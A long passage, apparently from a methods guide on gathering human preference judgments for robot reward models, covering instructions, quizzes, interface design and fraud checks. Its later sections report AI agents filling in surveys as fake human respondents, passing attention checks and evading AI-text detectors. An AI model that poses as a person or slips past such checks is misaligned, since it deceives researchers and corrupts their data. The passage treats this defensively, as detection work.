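Robotics researchers would usually have to train people on one task and collect judgments on another, because they don't know the true reward for the task they care about. To imitate this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge a space game with different scoring rules. Training in partial return carried over well, but training in regret did not carry over at all. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group did find it harder to stay focused, rating the difficulty at 2.4 on a seven-point scale against 1.2 for the partial-return group, but 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end. They also rated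 their own skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 against 6.0, so the difficulty of the arithmetic may matter more than fatigue.

Changing a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage answers based on change in expected return. But the answers moved significantly closer to the regret model. The question about decision-making, which was meant to encourage answers based on regret, produced answers that fit the regret model slightly less well than those to the neutral question. Researchers should try a reworded question on a few people before assuming that it works.

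All but the first experiment were small, and the statistical tests treated each answer as independent. Fifty answers from each of ten people provide less evidence than one answer from each of 500 people, because one person's habits affect all 50 of their answers. The researchers also excluded many annotators for poor comprehension or inattention. In the experiment on wording, 33 of 60 people failed the checks. In the same-game training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, and only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The regret training may have taught people the game itself, or the people who remained in the other groups may have been unusually attentive.

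### Does training manufacture the answers?

If a researcher teaches annotators that the better path always has the higher score so far, and then asks them which path has the higher score so far, they are comparing scores rather than expressing a preference. Their answers will fit the software's assumptions well because the researcher taught them those assumptions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that a person's goals are separate from how she uses them to choose between two clips, and that their methods change only how she chooses. Someone who cares a lot about safety and a little about speed can keep those goals whether she judges outcomes or decisions. They also considered whether the training had merely taught people the scoring rules more thoroughly, which should have made the answers fit both models better. In the main experiments, however, each group's answers fitted its own target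 model best.

The reply is reasonable, but these experiments cannot confirm it. The researchers gave every annotator her goals, in the form of the scoring rules, so there were no personal goals for training to change. People also followed a rule they only partly believed in. After the same-game training, those taught the partial-return rule rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 out of 7, while those taught the regret rule gave 6.3, so teaching partial return overrides people's own judgment more than teaching regret does.

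No question is entirely neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system. A researcher who leaves "better" undefined still influences the answers, but doesn't know in which direction. Training annotators makes sense when the researcher is entitled to set the goal, for example when a factory has decided what counts as a good weld. It makes much less sense when the study is meant to find out what people want from a household robot, because the training may replace the judgments the researcher set out to collect.

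### Writing the instruction sheet

Most annotators of robot behaviour get a page of instructions and no training in calculating regret. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a short, detailed instruction sheet, which they published in full.

An instruction sheet should start with the goal. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they could see in the clip. This steers people towards judging by partial return, which is also what the training software assumed. *Drink Delivery Experiment*, an instruction page from Stanford's ILIAD robotics group, instead asks people to train a restaurant robot to bring a drink in the way they personally prefer. The page illustrates five factors, including which drink the robot brings, whether it carries the drink over a hot stove, and how fast it moves. It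 mentions that customers often like fast service but that a slow robot may feel safer, and it leaves the choice to the annotator. A sheet should make clear whether annotators are to apply a rule, as in the first case, or follow their own tastes, as in the second, because otherwise some will do one and some the other.

If the researcher does have a rule, the sheet should rank the criteria, because they will sometimes conflict. For Ant, the walking robot on which human answers beat scripted ones, the contractors' first criterion was whether the robot was standing upright or, failing that, how high its centre was. Speed counted only if both robots were upright or neither was. The scripted annotator's reward function added a bonus for staying upright to its other terms, so enough speed could make up for a fall. Under the contractors' ranking it could not, which may be why the robot learned more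 from their answers.

The Ant result comes from a single training run. It also makes accuracy harder to measure, because a contractor who followed the sheet would choose a slow upright robot over a fast fallen one, and that choice could count as a mistake when checked against the scripted answers.

Criteria also need precise terms. The 2017 sheet defines the "center" of Hopper, the one-legged robot, as the joint closest to its pointy end, and ranks moving left below standing still. But it doesn't define how close two robots must be to count as "roughly tied", so two careful contractors could start using the tiebreaker at different points. An example of a pair that barely counts as a tie would have helped.

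Worked examples are most useful where a reader is likely to get something wrong. On the Stanford page, people use a slider to show how much better one robot motion is than another. Many people would naturally use it to show how sure they are. To prevent this, the page describes two motions that are identical except that one is slightly faster. An annotator may be certain that the faster one is better, but she should move the slider only a little because the difference is small. Yuan and colleagues also gave their crowdworkers five worked examples with explanations, and tested how the examples affected accuracy.

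Before judging Atari clips, the 2017 contractors had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips are hard to follow for someone who has never played it.

The last part of an instruction sheet should cover edge cases. Clips often start mid-action, so one robot may already be in trouble when its clip begins. The Atari instructions told contractors to ignore how the player got into its situation. They were to treat its performance as average if it had died before the clip started, but as definitely bad if the clip showed the death. For Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, the sheet says that being close for a while and then far away is worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. Few people would guess that rule, so without it annotators would probably disagree.

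A sheet for the toast task could be as short as this:

> Choose the attempt that leaves the toast in one piece on the plate. If both attempts do this, or neither does, choose the one in which the robot handles the toast more gently. Ignore speed. Toast that hangs over the edge of the plate counts as on the plate, but toast that touches the table at any point does not. If the robot's arm hides the toast at the end of either video, answer "can't tell".

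The sentence about speed is for people like Ana and Ben, who always chose the faster robot. Researchers usually learn they need such a sentence by watching a few people try the task.

### Practice with feedback

Some researchers have annotators practise before the real work begins. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) trained 20 graduate-level annotators to score AI-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. They gave each video two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the physics looked right and one for whether the video carried out the instruction. They did four practice rounds, each with a pool of 100 videos. After each round, reviewers compared the scores with the written definitions and gave feedback on disagreements.

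In the first round, two annotators gave the same video the same score 32.8% of the time, compared with the 20% that random guessing on a five-point scale would produce. Agreement was 39.0% and 38.3% in the next two rounds and 52.9% in the last. The share of scores within one point of each other rose from 76.2% to 92.1%, and the average difference fell from 0.98 to 0.58 points.

These figures measure agreement, and accuracy may not have risen with it. Suppose a robot's gripper bends slightly in a video, and annotators learn from the reviewers' feedback to treat this as a minor fault worth a 4. If a real gripper could not bend that way and the video deserves a 2, all 20 annotators have learned the same mistake. Agreement can also rise when annotators avoid extreme scores, since two people who always answer 3 agree every time. It could also have risen if the videos in the last round were easier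 to score. To show that accuracy improved, the researchers would need to compare each round's scores with reference answers from people who had no part in the training.

Even so, the practice was probably worthwhile. Annotators who initially agree on a third of the videos are clearly using the scale differently, and a researcher cannot interpret a score without knowing what the annotator meant by it. For their final benchmark, Ma and colleagues also had a second annotator review each set of scores and an expert settle the result, rather than relying on agreement alone.

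### What the screen shows

Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds based on how long people took to compare them. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and they tried to choose the shortest clip for which this was true. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame. When they replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, performance changed greatly, and they estimated that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

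The right clip length depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the Atari game Qbert were confusing, which might explain why the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level. A two-second clip is long enough to show whether a robot is running, but not whether it will get the toast to the plate. A whole rollout shows the result, but the annotator's answer doesn't show which moment made the difference. This hardly matters when ranking finished policies, because the researcher only wants to know which policy did better.

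The Stanford page has a button that restarts both videos at the same moment. If one video starts a second late, its robot can look slower than it is. Synchronised playback matters most when the instructions mention speed, and it takes little work to provide.

Jangir and colleagues hide from annotators which policy produced each video, and Ma and colleagues hide which model generated each one. Crowdworkers are unlikely to recognise the name of a robot policy, but researchers judging their own work will. Even a crowdworker can guess which result the researcher hopes for if the videos are labelled "baseline" and "ours".

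Annotators who favour one side of the screen can bias a comparison if the same policy always appears on that side. Suppose two policies are equally good, the new one always appears on the left, and one annotator in ten always clicks on the left-hand video. The new policy then wins 55% of comparisons. If software chooses the sides at random, these clicks cancel out on average and the new policy's win rate returns to 50%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised both the sides and the order of the pairs. They also added a mirrored copy of each answer to the training data so that the reward model could not learn to favour a position. Mirroring doesn't correct the annotator's own bias, because a wrong answer is still wrong in the mirrored copy.

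**Other information.** Anything else on the screen can influence the answer. When Ma and colleagues' annotators scored the physics of a video in training, they could not see the instruction, so a failed task was less likely to lower the physics score. For a larger training set of about 12,000 videos, the annotators corrected draft scores where necessary. Each draft score was the average of ratings from three AI models. This saves a lot of work, but a tired annotator can leave the draft unchanged, and the result looks the same as a considered judgment.

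### Which answers the buttons allow

Many interfaces offer a "tie" button, and some add "can't tell". The two mean different things. A tie means that the annotator understood both clips and found them about equally good. "Can't tell" means that she could not make the comparison, perhaps because the robot was out of view. Christiano and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues encode an answer as a pair of numbers, one for each segment. The penalty in training is

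$$-\left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the two numbers. In the earlier example with the toast segments, the reward model gave A a 73% chance of being preferred.

| Answer | Encoding $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ | Penalty when the model gives A 73% |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 0) | 0.31 |
| B is better | (0, 1) | 1.31 |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.81 |
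| Can't tell | Discarded | None |

A tie trains the reward model to score two segments equally, because the penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores match. If the interface has no "can't tell" button, confused annotators may click "tie" for segments that are not equally good, which trains the model on a false label.

Discarding "can't tell" answers also skews the data toward easier pairs. Under the 2017 instructions for Atari, contractors were to use "can't tell" only if they were truly confused. In the same-game training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the control group answered "can't tell" for 27 of its 500 pairs, compared with 3 such answers in the partial-return group and 9 in the regret group. People with a clear rule apparently found fewer pairs impossible to judge.

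Jangir and colleagues record ties but leave them out when they calculate their ranking, which can hide how similar two policies are. Suppose one policy beats another 30 times, loses 10 times and ties 60 times. Without the ties, the record is 30 to 10, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the first policy three times the strength of the second. A record of 75 to 25 with no ties would give the same result, although in the first case most viewers saw no difference. Publishing the number of ties beside the ranking would let readers tell these cases apart.

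Annotators can score each clip instead of comparing two. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. They also tested both formats with scripted answers, which removed human inconsistency from the test. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to predict. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

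Scores remain useful because a comparison cannot show that both robots failed. If one robot drops the toast on the floor and another drops it on the table, the second may win the comparison, even though nobody would want to use that robot. The 2026 scores from Ma and colleagues can record that both failed. Their practice rounds show how much work it takes to get people to use a scale the same way.

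Other formats fall between the two. The slider on the Stanford page records how much better one motion is. The software from Yuan and colleagues (2024) also lets annotators compare two clips on several qualities separately. For a simulated walking robot, these were speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human the movement looked. The software encodes each answer the same way as an ordinary comparison, and the researchers could then train a policy that changed its speed or height on request. Separate questions also make two annotators less likely to disagree merely because one cares more about speed and the other about posture.

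### Asking for written reasons

Jangir and colleagues have annotators describe what each robot did before choosing between the two, and they credit these explanations with improving accuracy. Their paper doesn't report the size of the gain or how many people they compared. Annotators also had to pass a qualifying quiz, which would raise accuracy by itself. The claim is best treated as the researchers' impression.

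Asking annotators to explain their choices plausibly improves the quality of their judgments. To describe both attempts, a person has to watch both videos, and someone who clicks at random has to do extra work to hide it. Reasons also help a researcher find out why people disagree. If Ana writes that she chose a robot "because it finished first", the researcher can see that she missed the instruction to ignore speed. The researcher could not learn this from her answers alone. Ma and colleagues likewise asked for short notes on the visible evidence behind each score, and later used the notes to train an AI judge to explain its scores.

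The main disadvantage of asking workers for written reasons is that even one sentence takes several times as long as the few seconds needed to click, so the same budget buys far fewer answers. Workers can also have a language model write the sentence. One compromise is to ask for reasons during practice and on a random sample of the real pairs. A researcher could test whether writing reasons improves accuracy by randomly assigning similar workers to write them or not, and giving both groups the same pairs with known answers.

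## Testing annotators with questions whose answers are known

A researcher can test annotators by giving them some pairs whose right answer she already knows. In the toast task, for example, one video might show the toast whole on the plate and the other show it on the floor. The results depend heavily on how many of these questions she asks, how hard they are, and whose answers she treats as correct.

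### Quizzes, hidden questions and attention checks

Annotators take an entry quiz before the paid work. Jangir and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers ten pairs of robot videos, deliberately chosen so that one robot clearly did better, and admitted those who judged at least eight pairs correctly. A quiz shows whether a worker understood the task and watched the quiz videos, but the worker may stop paying attention afterward.

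Hidden known-answer questions look like ordinary pairs and appear among them, so annotators cannot save their effort for the test. Balsells and colleagues included four among each worker's 12 questions. These four came from a separate control task, so they tested whether the worker understood what "closer to the goal" meant, but not how well she judged the rooms the robot was learning to cross. Testing took up a third of the answers because each worker stayed for only about two minutes. For someone who judges several hundred pairs, one known pair in twenty may be enough.

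An attention check is a question that annotators can answer correctly just by following written instructions. For example, the text above a pair of videos might tell the annotator to click "tie" regardless of what the videos show. An annotator who fails has probably not read the page, but passing is weak evidence that her other answers are good, because the check requires no judgment about robots.

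| Cause of a wrong answer | Entry quiz | Hidden known-answer questions | Attention check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Rarely detects it | Give a rough error rate | Rarely detects it |
| Misunderstood task | Detects it if the pairs are well chosen | Detect it if the pairs are well chosen | Does not detect it |
| Clicking without watching | Detects it at the start | Detect it throughout the work | Detects it if the person also skips the text |
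| Different preferences | May count them as errors | May count them as errors | Unaffected |

Ana and Ben, who always chose the faster robot in the toast example, would pass any attention check. They would also score ten out of ten on a quiz in which the faster robot is always the better one. But they would score only two out of ten on the pairs from that example, because the faster robot ruins the toast in eight of them. A researcher should therefore list the likely misreadings of her instructions and, for each one, include pairs on which it leads to the wrong answer.

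### What a pass mark achieves

Suppose an annotator answers each of $n$ questions correctly with probability $p$, and her answers are independent. Her chance of getting at least $k$ right is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

An annotator who guesses between two answers on each of ten questions is equally likely to give any of the 1,024 possible sets of answers. Of these, 45 contain exactly eight right answers, 10 contain nine and one contains ten, so she has a 56 in 1,024 chance, or 5.5%, of getting the eight right answers needed to pass Jangir and colleagues' quiz.

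| Pass mark | Guesser (50% accurate) | 70% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 (Balsells and colleagues) | 31% | 65% | 95% |
| 8 of 10 (Jangir and colleagues) | 5.5% | 38% | 93% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 24% | 96% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 3.5% | 68% |

A longer quiz with the same 80% pass mark separates people better at every level. Raising the mark to 90% rejects nearly all the mediocre annotators but also a third of the good ones. Chloe, who was 80% accurate in the toast example, would fail the 8-of-10 quiz about one time in three.

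Extra answer options change the odds of passing by guessing. Jangir and colleagues' interface also has a "tie" button, and someone who picks among the three buttons at random passes only 0.3% of the time. But a guesser who notices that one robot always does clearly better will never click "tie", so the 5.5% chance of passing by guessing between the two robots is the safer figure. Balsells and colleagues asked four questions and allowed one wrong answer and one "I don't know". A worker who answers "I don't know" once and flips a coin for the other three questions passes half the time, compared with 31% for a worker who flips a coin for all four.

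Balsells and colleagues discarded 12 of their 78 workers, though some of the 12 may only have left questions unanswered. A worker who answers by flipping a coin has a 69% chance of failing the test. If all 12 answered this way, about 17 such workers probably took part, and about five of them were among the 66 accepted.

The effect of a quiz also depends on who applies. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 20 guess, 30 are right 70% of the time and 50 are right 90% of the time, for an average accuracy of 76%. The 8-of-10 quiz admits about 59 applicants. Only one is a guesser, but 11 or 12 are from the 70% group, so the quiz is much better at removing guessers than at removing people who are somewhat inaccurate. Average accuracy rises to 85%.

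A quiz screens out fewer inaccurate annotators when they get a second attempt. Prolific requires researchers to allow a second attempt at a comprehension check, as Xu and Malkin (2026) note in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, a study of chatbot use in online surveys. If the second attempt uses ten new pairs, the chance of passing a quiz that requires 8 correct answers out of 10 rises from 5.5% to 11% for someone who guesses, and from 38% to 62% for an annotator who is right 70% of the time. If it uses the same pairs and the annotator has learned which answers were wrong, she only has to reverse them. Workers can also share answers, so a large pool of questions is safer than a fixed set of ten.

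### What twenty answers can show

An annotator who gets 18 of 20 known pairs right may not be 90% accurate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this problem, gives the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. With $\hat p$ as the observed share of right answers and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

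If an annotator answers 18 of 20 known questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from roughly 70% to 97%. This rules out guessing, but the annotator could be excellent or could be wrong on a quarter of pairs. With 90 of 100 correct, the interval narrows to 83% to 94%. Few robot studies could ask each annotator that many known questions. In *PAWS*, each person judged only 50 pairs per task.

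Twenty questions with known answers are enough to exclude annotators who clearly fail, but too few to rank the rest. The researcher can learn more about the crowd as a whole, because 50 annotators answering 20 such questions each give 1,000 answers. These answers are not independent, however, because each person contributes 20 of them.

### The filter in Uni-RLHF

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues measured how much examples and testing improved a crowd's answers. Their roughly 100 workers were aged 18 to 45, came from many professions, and had no background in robotics. Each received a task description with rules for judging and the five worked examples mentioned earlier.

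While the crowd was labeling, the researchers compared its answers with a small set of their own and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, which the paper doesn't give. They also looked for common mistakes as the answers came in and used what they found to improve the task description.

The procedure was tested on a simulated car turning left at an intersection. Three rules applied, in order of priority. First, a car that reached the finish beat one that did not. Second, a car that collided or left the road lost to one that did neither. If those rules did not decide the comparison, the car with the higher average speed won, but annotators could answer "equal" if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second.

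The researchers judged 300 segments themselves as a reference. Annotators then judged 100 segments in each of five crowdsourcing instances, under three conditions. In the first they saw only the task description, in the second they also saw the five examples, and in the third the researchers applied the filter as well. Each addition improved accuracy significantly, and the full procedure reached 98% agreement with the researchers.

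The last gain may come largely from selecting better annotators. Suppose five annotators are right 99%, 98%, 97%, 85% and 80% of the time, an average of 92%. If the researcher drops the last two, the average rises to 98%, although no annotator has become more accurate. The remaining data are better, but she has paid for answers she throws away.

A filter can look better than it is because some annotators pass by luck. Suppose every annotator is 85% accurate and the researcher keeps those who get at least 18 of 20 known questions right. About 40% pass, and they average 93% on those 20 questions, but they are still only 85% accurate on everything else. If Yuan and colleagues filtered people and measured accuracy on the same questions, some of the 98% is due to luck. Testing the remaining annotators on new questions would remove this effect. Practice may also have raised the figure if the same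 people worked through the three conditions in order.

The task probably helped too. The published clips cover about five seconds of driving, so a difference of 0.2 metres per second puts one car only a metre ahead of the other. Policies trained for this task drove at about 10 metres per second, and few people could see a 2% difference in speed. The 98% agreement suggests that most pairs had an obvious answer, or that the researchers were also judging by eye.

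### What the Uni-RLHF policies show

Yuan and colleagues then trained policies using three sources of reward: a hand-written reward function for each task, a reward model trained on the answers of a scripted annotator that followed that function, and a reward model trained on the crowd's answers. The crowd judged 2,000 pairs for each task. On the robot and maze tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The table gives the results for one common training algorithm, with a simple reward model on the robot and maze tasks.

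| Tasks | Hand-written reward | Scripted answers | Crowd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking and running tasks | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Six maze tasks | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Nine robot-hand tasks | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Three driving tasks (success rate) | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Left turn only (success rate) | 53% | 52% | 70% |

Crowd answers did worse than scripted ones on the robot-hand tasks almost entirely because of one hammering task, where the policies scored 91 with crowd answers and 127 with scripted ones. The crowd figure is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 62, so a single bad run could explain the gap. With a more elaborate reward model that weights moments in a clip differently, the robot-hand averages were 54.1 with crowd answers and 55.4 with scripted ones.

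The choice of algorithm often mattered more than who gave the answers. On the walking and running tasks, a second training algorithm with the simple reward model scored 51.9 using crowd answers and 74.8 using scripted ones. With the elaborate reward model and the same answers, it scored 71.8 for the crowd and 63.3 for the script. Changing the reward model therefore moved the crowd from about 23 points behind the script to 8.5 points ahead.

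These results cannot show what the filter contributed, because Yuan and colleagues did not compare their policies with ones trained on the unfiltered answers. The left-turn result also has another explanation. The crowd's instructions put finishing and avoiding collisions ahead of speed, whereas the hand-written reward added up bonuses and penalties for distance, lane changes, collisions and more. In one example, the policy trained on crowd answers waited behind another car, while the one trained on the hand-written reward drove into it. Training on answers from a scripted annotator that followed the crowd's ranked rules might have produced an equally careful policy.

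High agreement with experts on a left turn may also not carry over to tasks with looser rules. The failure to predict the published crowd answers in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* is a reason for caution.

### Do easy questions predict accuracy on close pairs?

Two good policies will often produce videos that are hard to tell apart, but Jangir and colleagues' quiz contained only pairs with clear differences. The Bradley–Terry model can show why this matters if it includes a constant $\beta$ for how sharply an annotator distinguishes better from worse:

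$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two videos' scores. On clear pairs with $\Delta = 4$, an annotator with $\beta = 3$ is almost never wrong and one with $\beta = 1$ is right 98% of the time, so both nearly always pass a quiz that requires 8 of 10 correct answers. On close pairs with $\Delta = 0.5$, the first annotator is right 82% of the time and the second 62%.

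The workers who judged answers about long videos for *PlaylistEval* passed all 40 attention checks, but 7% of their judgments differed from the intended answer, and all three annotators agreed on only 126 of 152 pairs. The benchmark's wrong answers contain planted errors of known severity, so its researchers could also measure how difficulty affected two AI judges, which became steadily more accurate as the gap in severity between the two answers widened.

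One argument for easy quizzes is that they are meant to remove people who guess or have misunderstood the task, and that someone who fails on clear pairs is unlikely to do better on close ones. Mistakes on clear pairs also do more damage in training, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the gap in scores.

Testing annotators with known questions is a good defence if the answers will train a reward model. It is weaker if the researcher wants to rank two similar policies, because most of the evidence then comes from close pairs. She should include some close pairs among the known questions and report accuracy on them separately.

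### Whose answer counts as correct?

When test questions use close pairs, the expected answers reflect the researchers' own taste. Yuan and colleagues describe their filter as a way to align the crowd's intent with that of the experts, who were the researchers themselves. This seems fair for the driving task, since they had written rules that settled most pairs.

Questions with known answers can bias a study of what people want. Suppose that three of the ten quiz pairs for the toast task show a hygienic but untidy attempt beside a tidy but unhygienic one, and the researchers mark the tidy one as correct because they prefer tidiness. A careful annotator who cares more about hygiene gets the other seven right, scores 7 and fails. The remaining annotators all prefer tidiness and agree closely, so the study presents the researchers' taste as the public's.

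Jangir and colleagues' easy pairs largely avoid penalising annotators for their preferences, because almost nobody prefers the robot that fails. However, easy questions reveal little about how annotators make close judgments. Hard questions reveal more, and researchers can reduce the risk of penalising preferences by basing them on facts. For example, a simulator's records can show whether the toast touched the table, even if the contact is barely visible on camera. To test whether annotators can tell which robot moved faster, a researcher can show the same rollout twice, with one copy slowed by 10%.

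Where no such fact is available, the researcher can first have several people outside the project answer the candidate questions, then keep only those on which nearly all agree. The remaining questions will be mostly easy, but fair. She should also recheck any question that otherwise accurate annotators keep getting "wrong", since the reference answer may be incorrect.

### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

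Xu and Malkin measured chatbot use in July and August 2025 with a short survey about drones. Their 250 participants lived in the US and had approval rates above 98%. In the basic version of the survey, the researchers suspected that 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk had used a chatbot. The Prolific figure represents only four people, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 19%.

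They suspected anyone who admitted using AI, pasted at least once per written question, or both copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, but they could not confirm individual cases. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so some accounts may have belonged to people working together or to the same person.

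An annotator who only has to click on one of two short clips gains little from a chatbot, because asking it would take longer than the 3 to 5 seconds contractors needed to choose in 2017. Chatbots are a bigger problem when annotators must write reasons, because a worker can paste in a plausible paragraph about two videos she never watched.

Pasted text in a written answer may also be a sign that the same person's multiple-choice answers are unreliable. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin found that three commercial chatbots all answered the question correctly, so they suspect that some participants used a chatbot for the written answers but answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, without paying attention.

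Blocking copy and paste did not solve the problem. Of the 51 Mechanical Turk workers in a separate group who could not paste, 29.4% gave useless written answers, such as "yes" to an open question. At least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot, and 13.7% sent no keystroke data, which suggests they had disabled part of the page. It seems better to allow pasting and record it with participants' consent, as Xu and Malkin did in their other groups.

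Mechanical Turk workers can still give good answers. In *PlaylistEval*, their answers matched the intended ones 93% of the time. The benchmark's wrong answers differ from the right ones only in what the video shows, and the researchers discarded sets that two AI models could both rank correctly from the text alone. A worker who only pasted the text into a chatbot would therefore have had trouble reaching 93%.

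### Agents that complete the whole task

An AI agent can open the page, answer the questions and submit the answers without a person. Xu and Malkin found no agents among their participants in mid-2025. But in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents through a test survey 600 times, using three open models small enough to run on a single machine. The agents passed the survey's text and image attention checks in every run, so passing such a check is no longer evidence that the annotator is a person.

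Checks that require watching a video worked better in early 2026. *Mission Possible*, by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, compared people recruited online with AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that used Prolific, reports that in this comparison 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, while agents passed it in 17% of 240 runs. Models have improved quickly since then, so agents probably pass more often now.

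In a robot study, every known-answer pair also tests whether the annotator can interpret video. Software that only reads the page's text has to guess, so it fails a quiz as often as random guessing would. An agent that can interpret video is harder to catch. Jangir and colleagues had a vision-language model score their robot videos, and its ranking of six policies matched the crowd's exactly. Their model also received the simulator's record of where objects were, which a worker's agent would not have. Even so, an agent with a good video model might well pass a quiz made up of clear pairs.

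Such an agent could also introduce errors that ordinary quality control would miss. If twenty accounts use the same model, they make the same mistakes, so a majority vote will not correct them. The researcher would see accurate answers to the known questions and strong agreement on the rest, and would report a model's preferences as those of twenty people.

### Timing and playback records

Response times are most useful for spotting careless answers when the clips are long. Suppose two 20-second rollouts of a robot serving toast play side by side, and the toast reaches the plate in the last five seconds. An annotator who answers after six seconds cannot have seen the result. With clips of one or two seconds, a careless answer and a quick but careful one may be only a second apart.

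Researchers should compare an annotator's answer time with the length of the video, because comparing it with other people's times can mislead. Xu and Malkin expected suspected chatbot users to finish sooner than the others, but the suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, a difference that could have been due to chance. An agent can also wait before it answers.

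A web page can record when each video starts, pauses and ends, and whether its browser tab was visible. These records can show that a video played in a visible tab, but not that anyone watched it. They are still more direct evidence than a count of tab switches. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged anyone who left the page at least as many times as there were written questions. The rule classified about 80% of people correctly, but it missed many suspected chatbot users and flagged many people who were not suspected. For a video study, a better measure would probably be how long the tab was hidden while the videos played.

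Some interfaces could disable the answer buttons until both videos have ended. This prevents the fastest careless answers but also removes the timing evidence, because everyone takes at least the required time.

### Combining the checks

No single record is reliable against a determined cheat. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that AI-text detectors easily caught simple chatbot use but did little better than chance when an agent played a consistent, invented respondent. The agents still left traces in how they behaved across the survey. Because a cheat could remove individual traces with the right prompt, the researchers combined several, and the resulting detector's AUROC was 0.14 higher than that of the best text detector. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI response a higher suspicion score than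 a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) also combined sixteen pass/fail checks with two timing measures to cover LLM use ranging from a person who asks a model about a few survey questions to an agent that completes the whole survey.

Rejecting everyone who fails any one check would be a mistake. If each of sixteen checks wrongly fails 2% of honest people, and the failures are independent, 28% will fail at least one. A researcher can instead look for several signs together, such as a pasted explanation, a video that played in a hidden tab and a wrong answer to a clear pair.

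A researcher can also ask annotators whether they used AI. Xu and Malkin told participants that admitting AI use would not affect their pay, and 38.8% of those on Mechanical Turk in the basic survey admitted it. Nobody on Prolific did, including the few participants the researchers suspected. When the researchers tested browser agents, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

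Celebi and colleagues found high-quality data on some platforms but not others, and they recommend recruiting in two stages. For robot videos, a researcher could pay a large group to judge 20 pairs with known answers and invite back those who do well. If each returning annotator then judges five new pairs with known answers in each of 16 sessions, the researcher has 100 such judgments per person, enough to distinguish an annotator who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 95% of the time.

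## Measuring consistency and agreement

Known-answer questions work only on pairs that the researcher has already judged. For other pairs, she can measure consistency and agreement, which don't need a reference answer. Both require asking some questions more than once, so she has to plan them before collecting the data.

### Asking the same person twice

The simplest test of consistency is to show an annotator the same pair again later without telling her. With two possible answers, someone who clicks at random repeats her answer half the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) interprets a repeat rate near 50% as a sign that the annotator has no real opinion about the items.

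Annotators who make an effort also contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbot answers, had ten people repeat their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" judgments to test models.

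If a two-way question has a right answer, every contradiction contains one wrong answer, so someone who contradicts herself on 32% of repeated pairs is wrong in at least 16% of her answers to them. If she slips independently with probability $e$ each time, she contradicts herself with probability $2e(1-e)$, and a rate of 32% means she slips 20% of the time. Consistency therefore limits how accurate an annotator can be, but it does not guarantee any accuracy, as the toast example with Ana and Ben shows.

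Some repeated comparisons should swap the positions of the two videos to expose anyone who always clicks on the same side. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* links low consistency under swapping to people who put in little effort or don't do the task properly.

*Robots in the City* (2026) tested two vision-language models by repeating comparisons between street images showing a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot. The models repeated 81% and 82% of their choices when the images stayed in place, and 74% and 75% when the images switched sides. Consistency was 92% to 94% in both conditions for the delivery robot against the humanoid, where the models clearly favoured one, but fell as low as 52% after a swap for the delivery robot against no robot.

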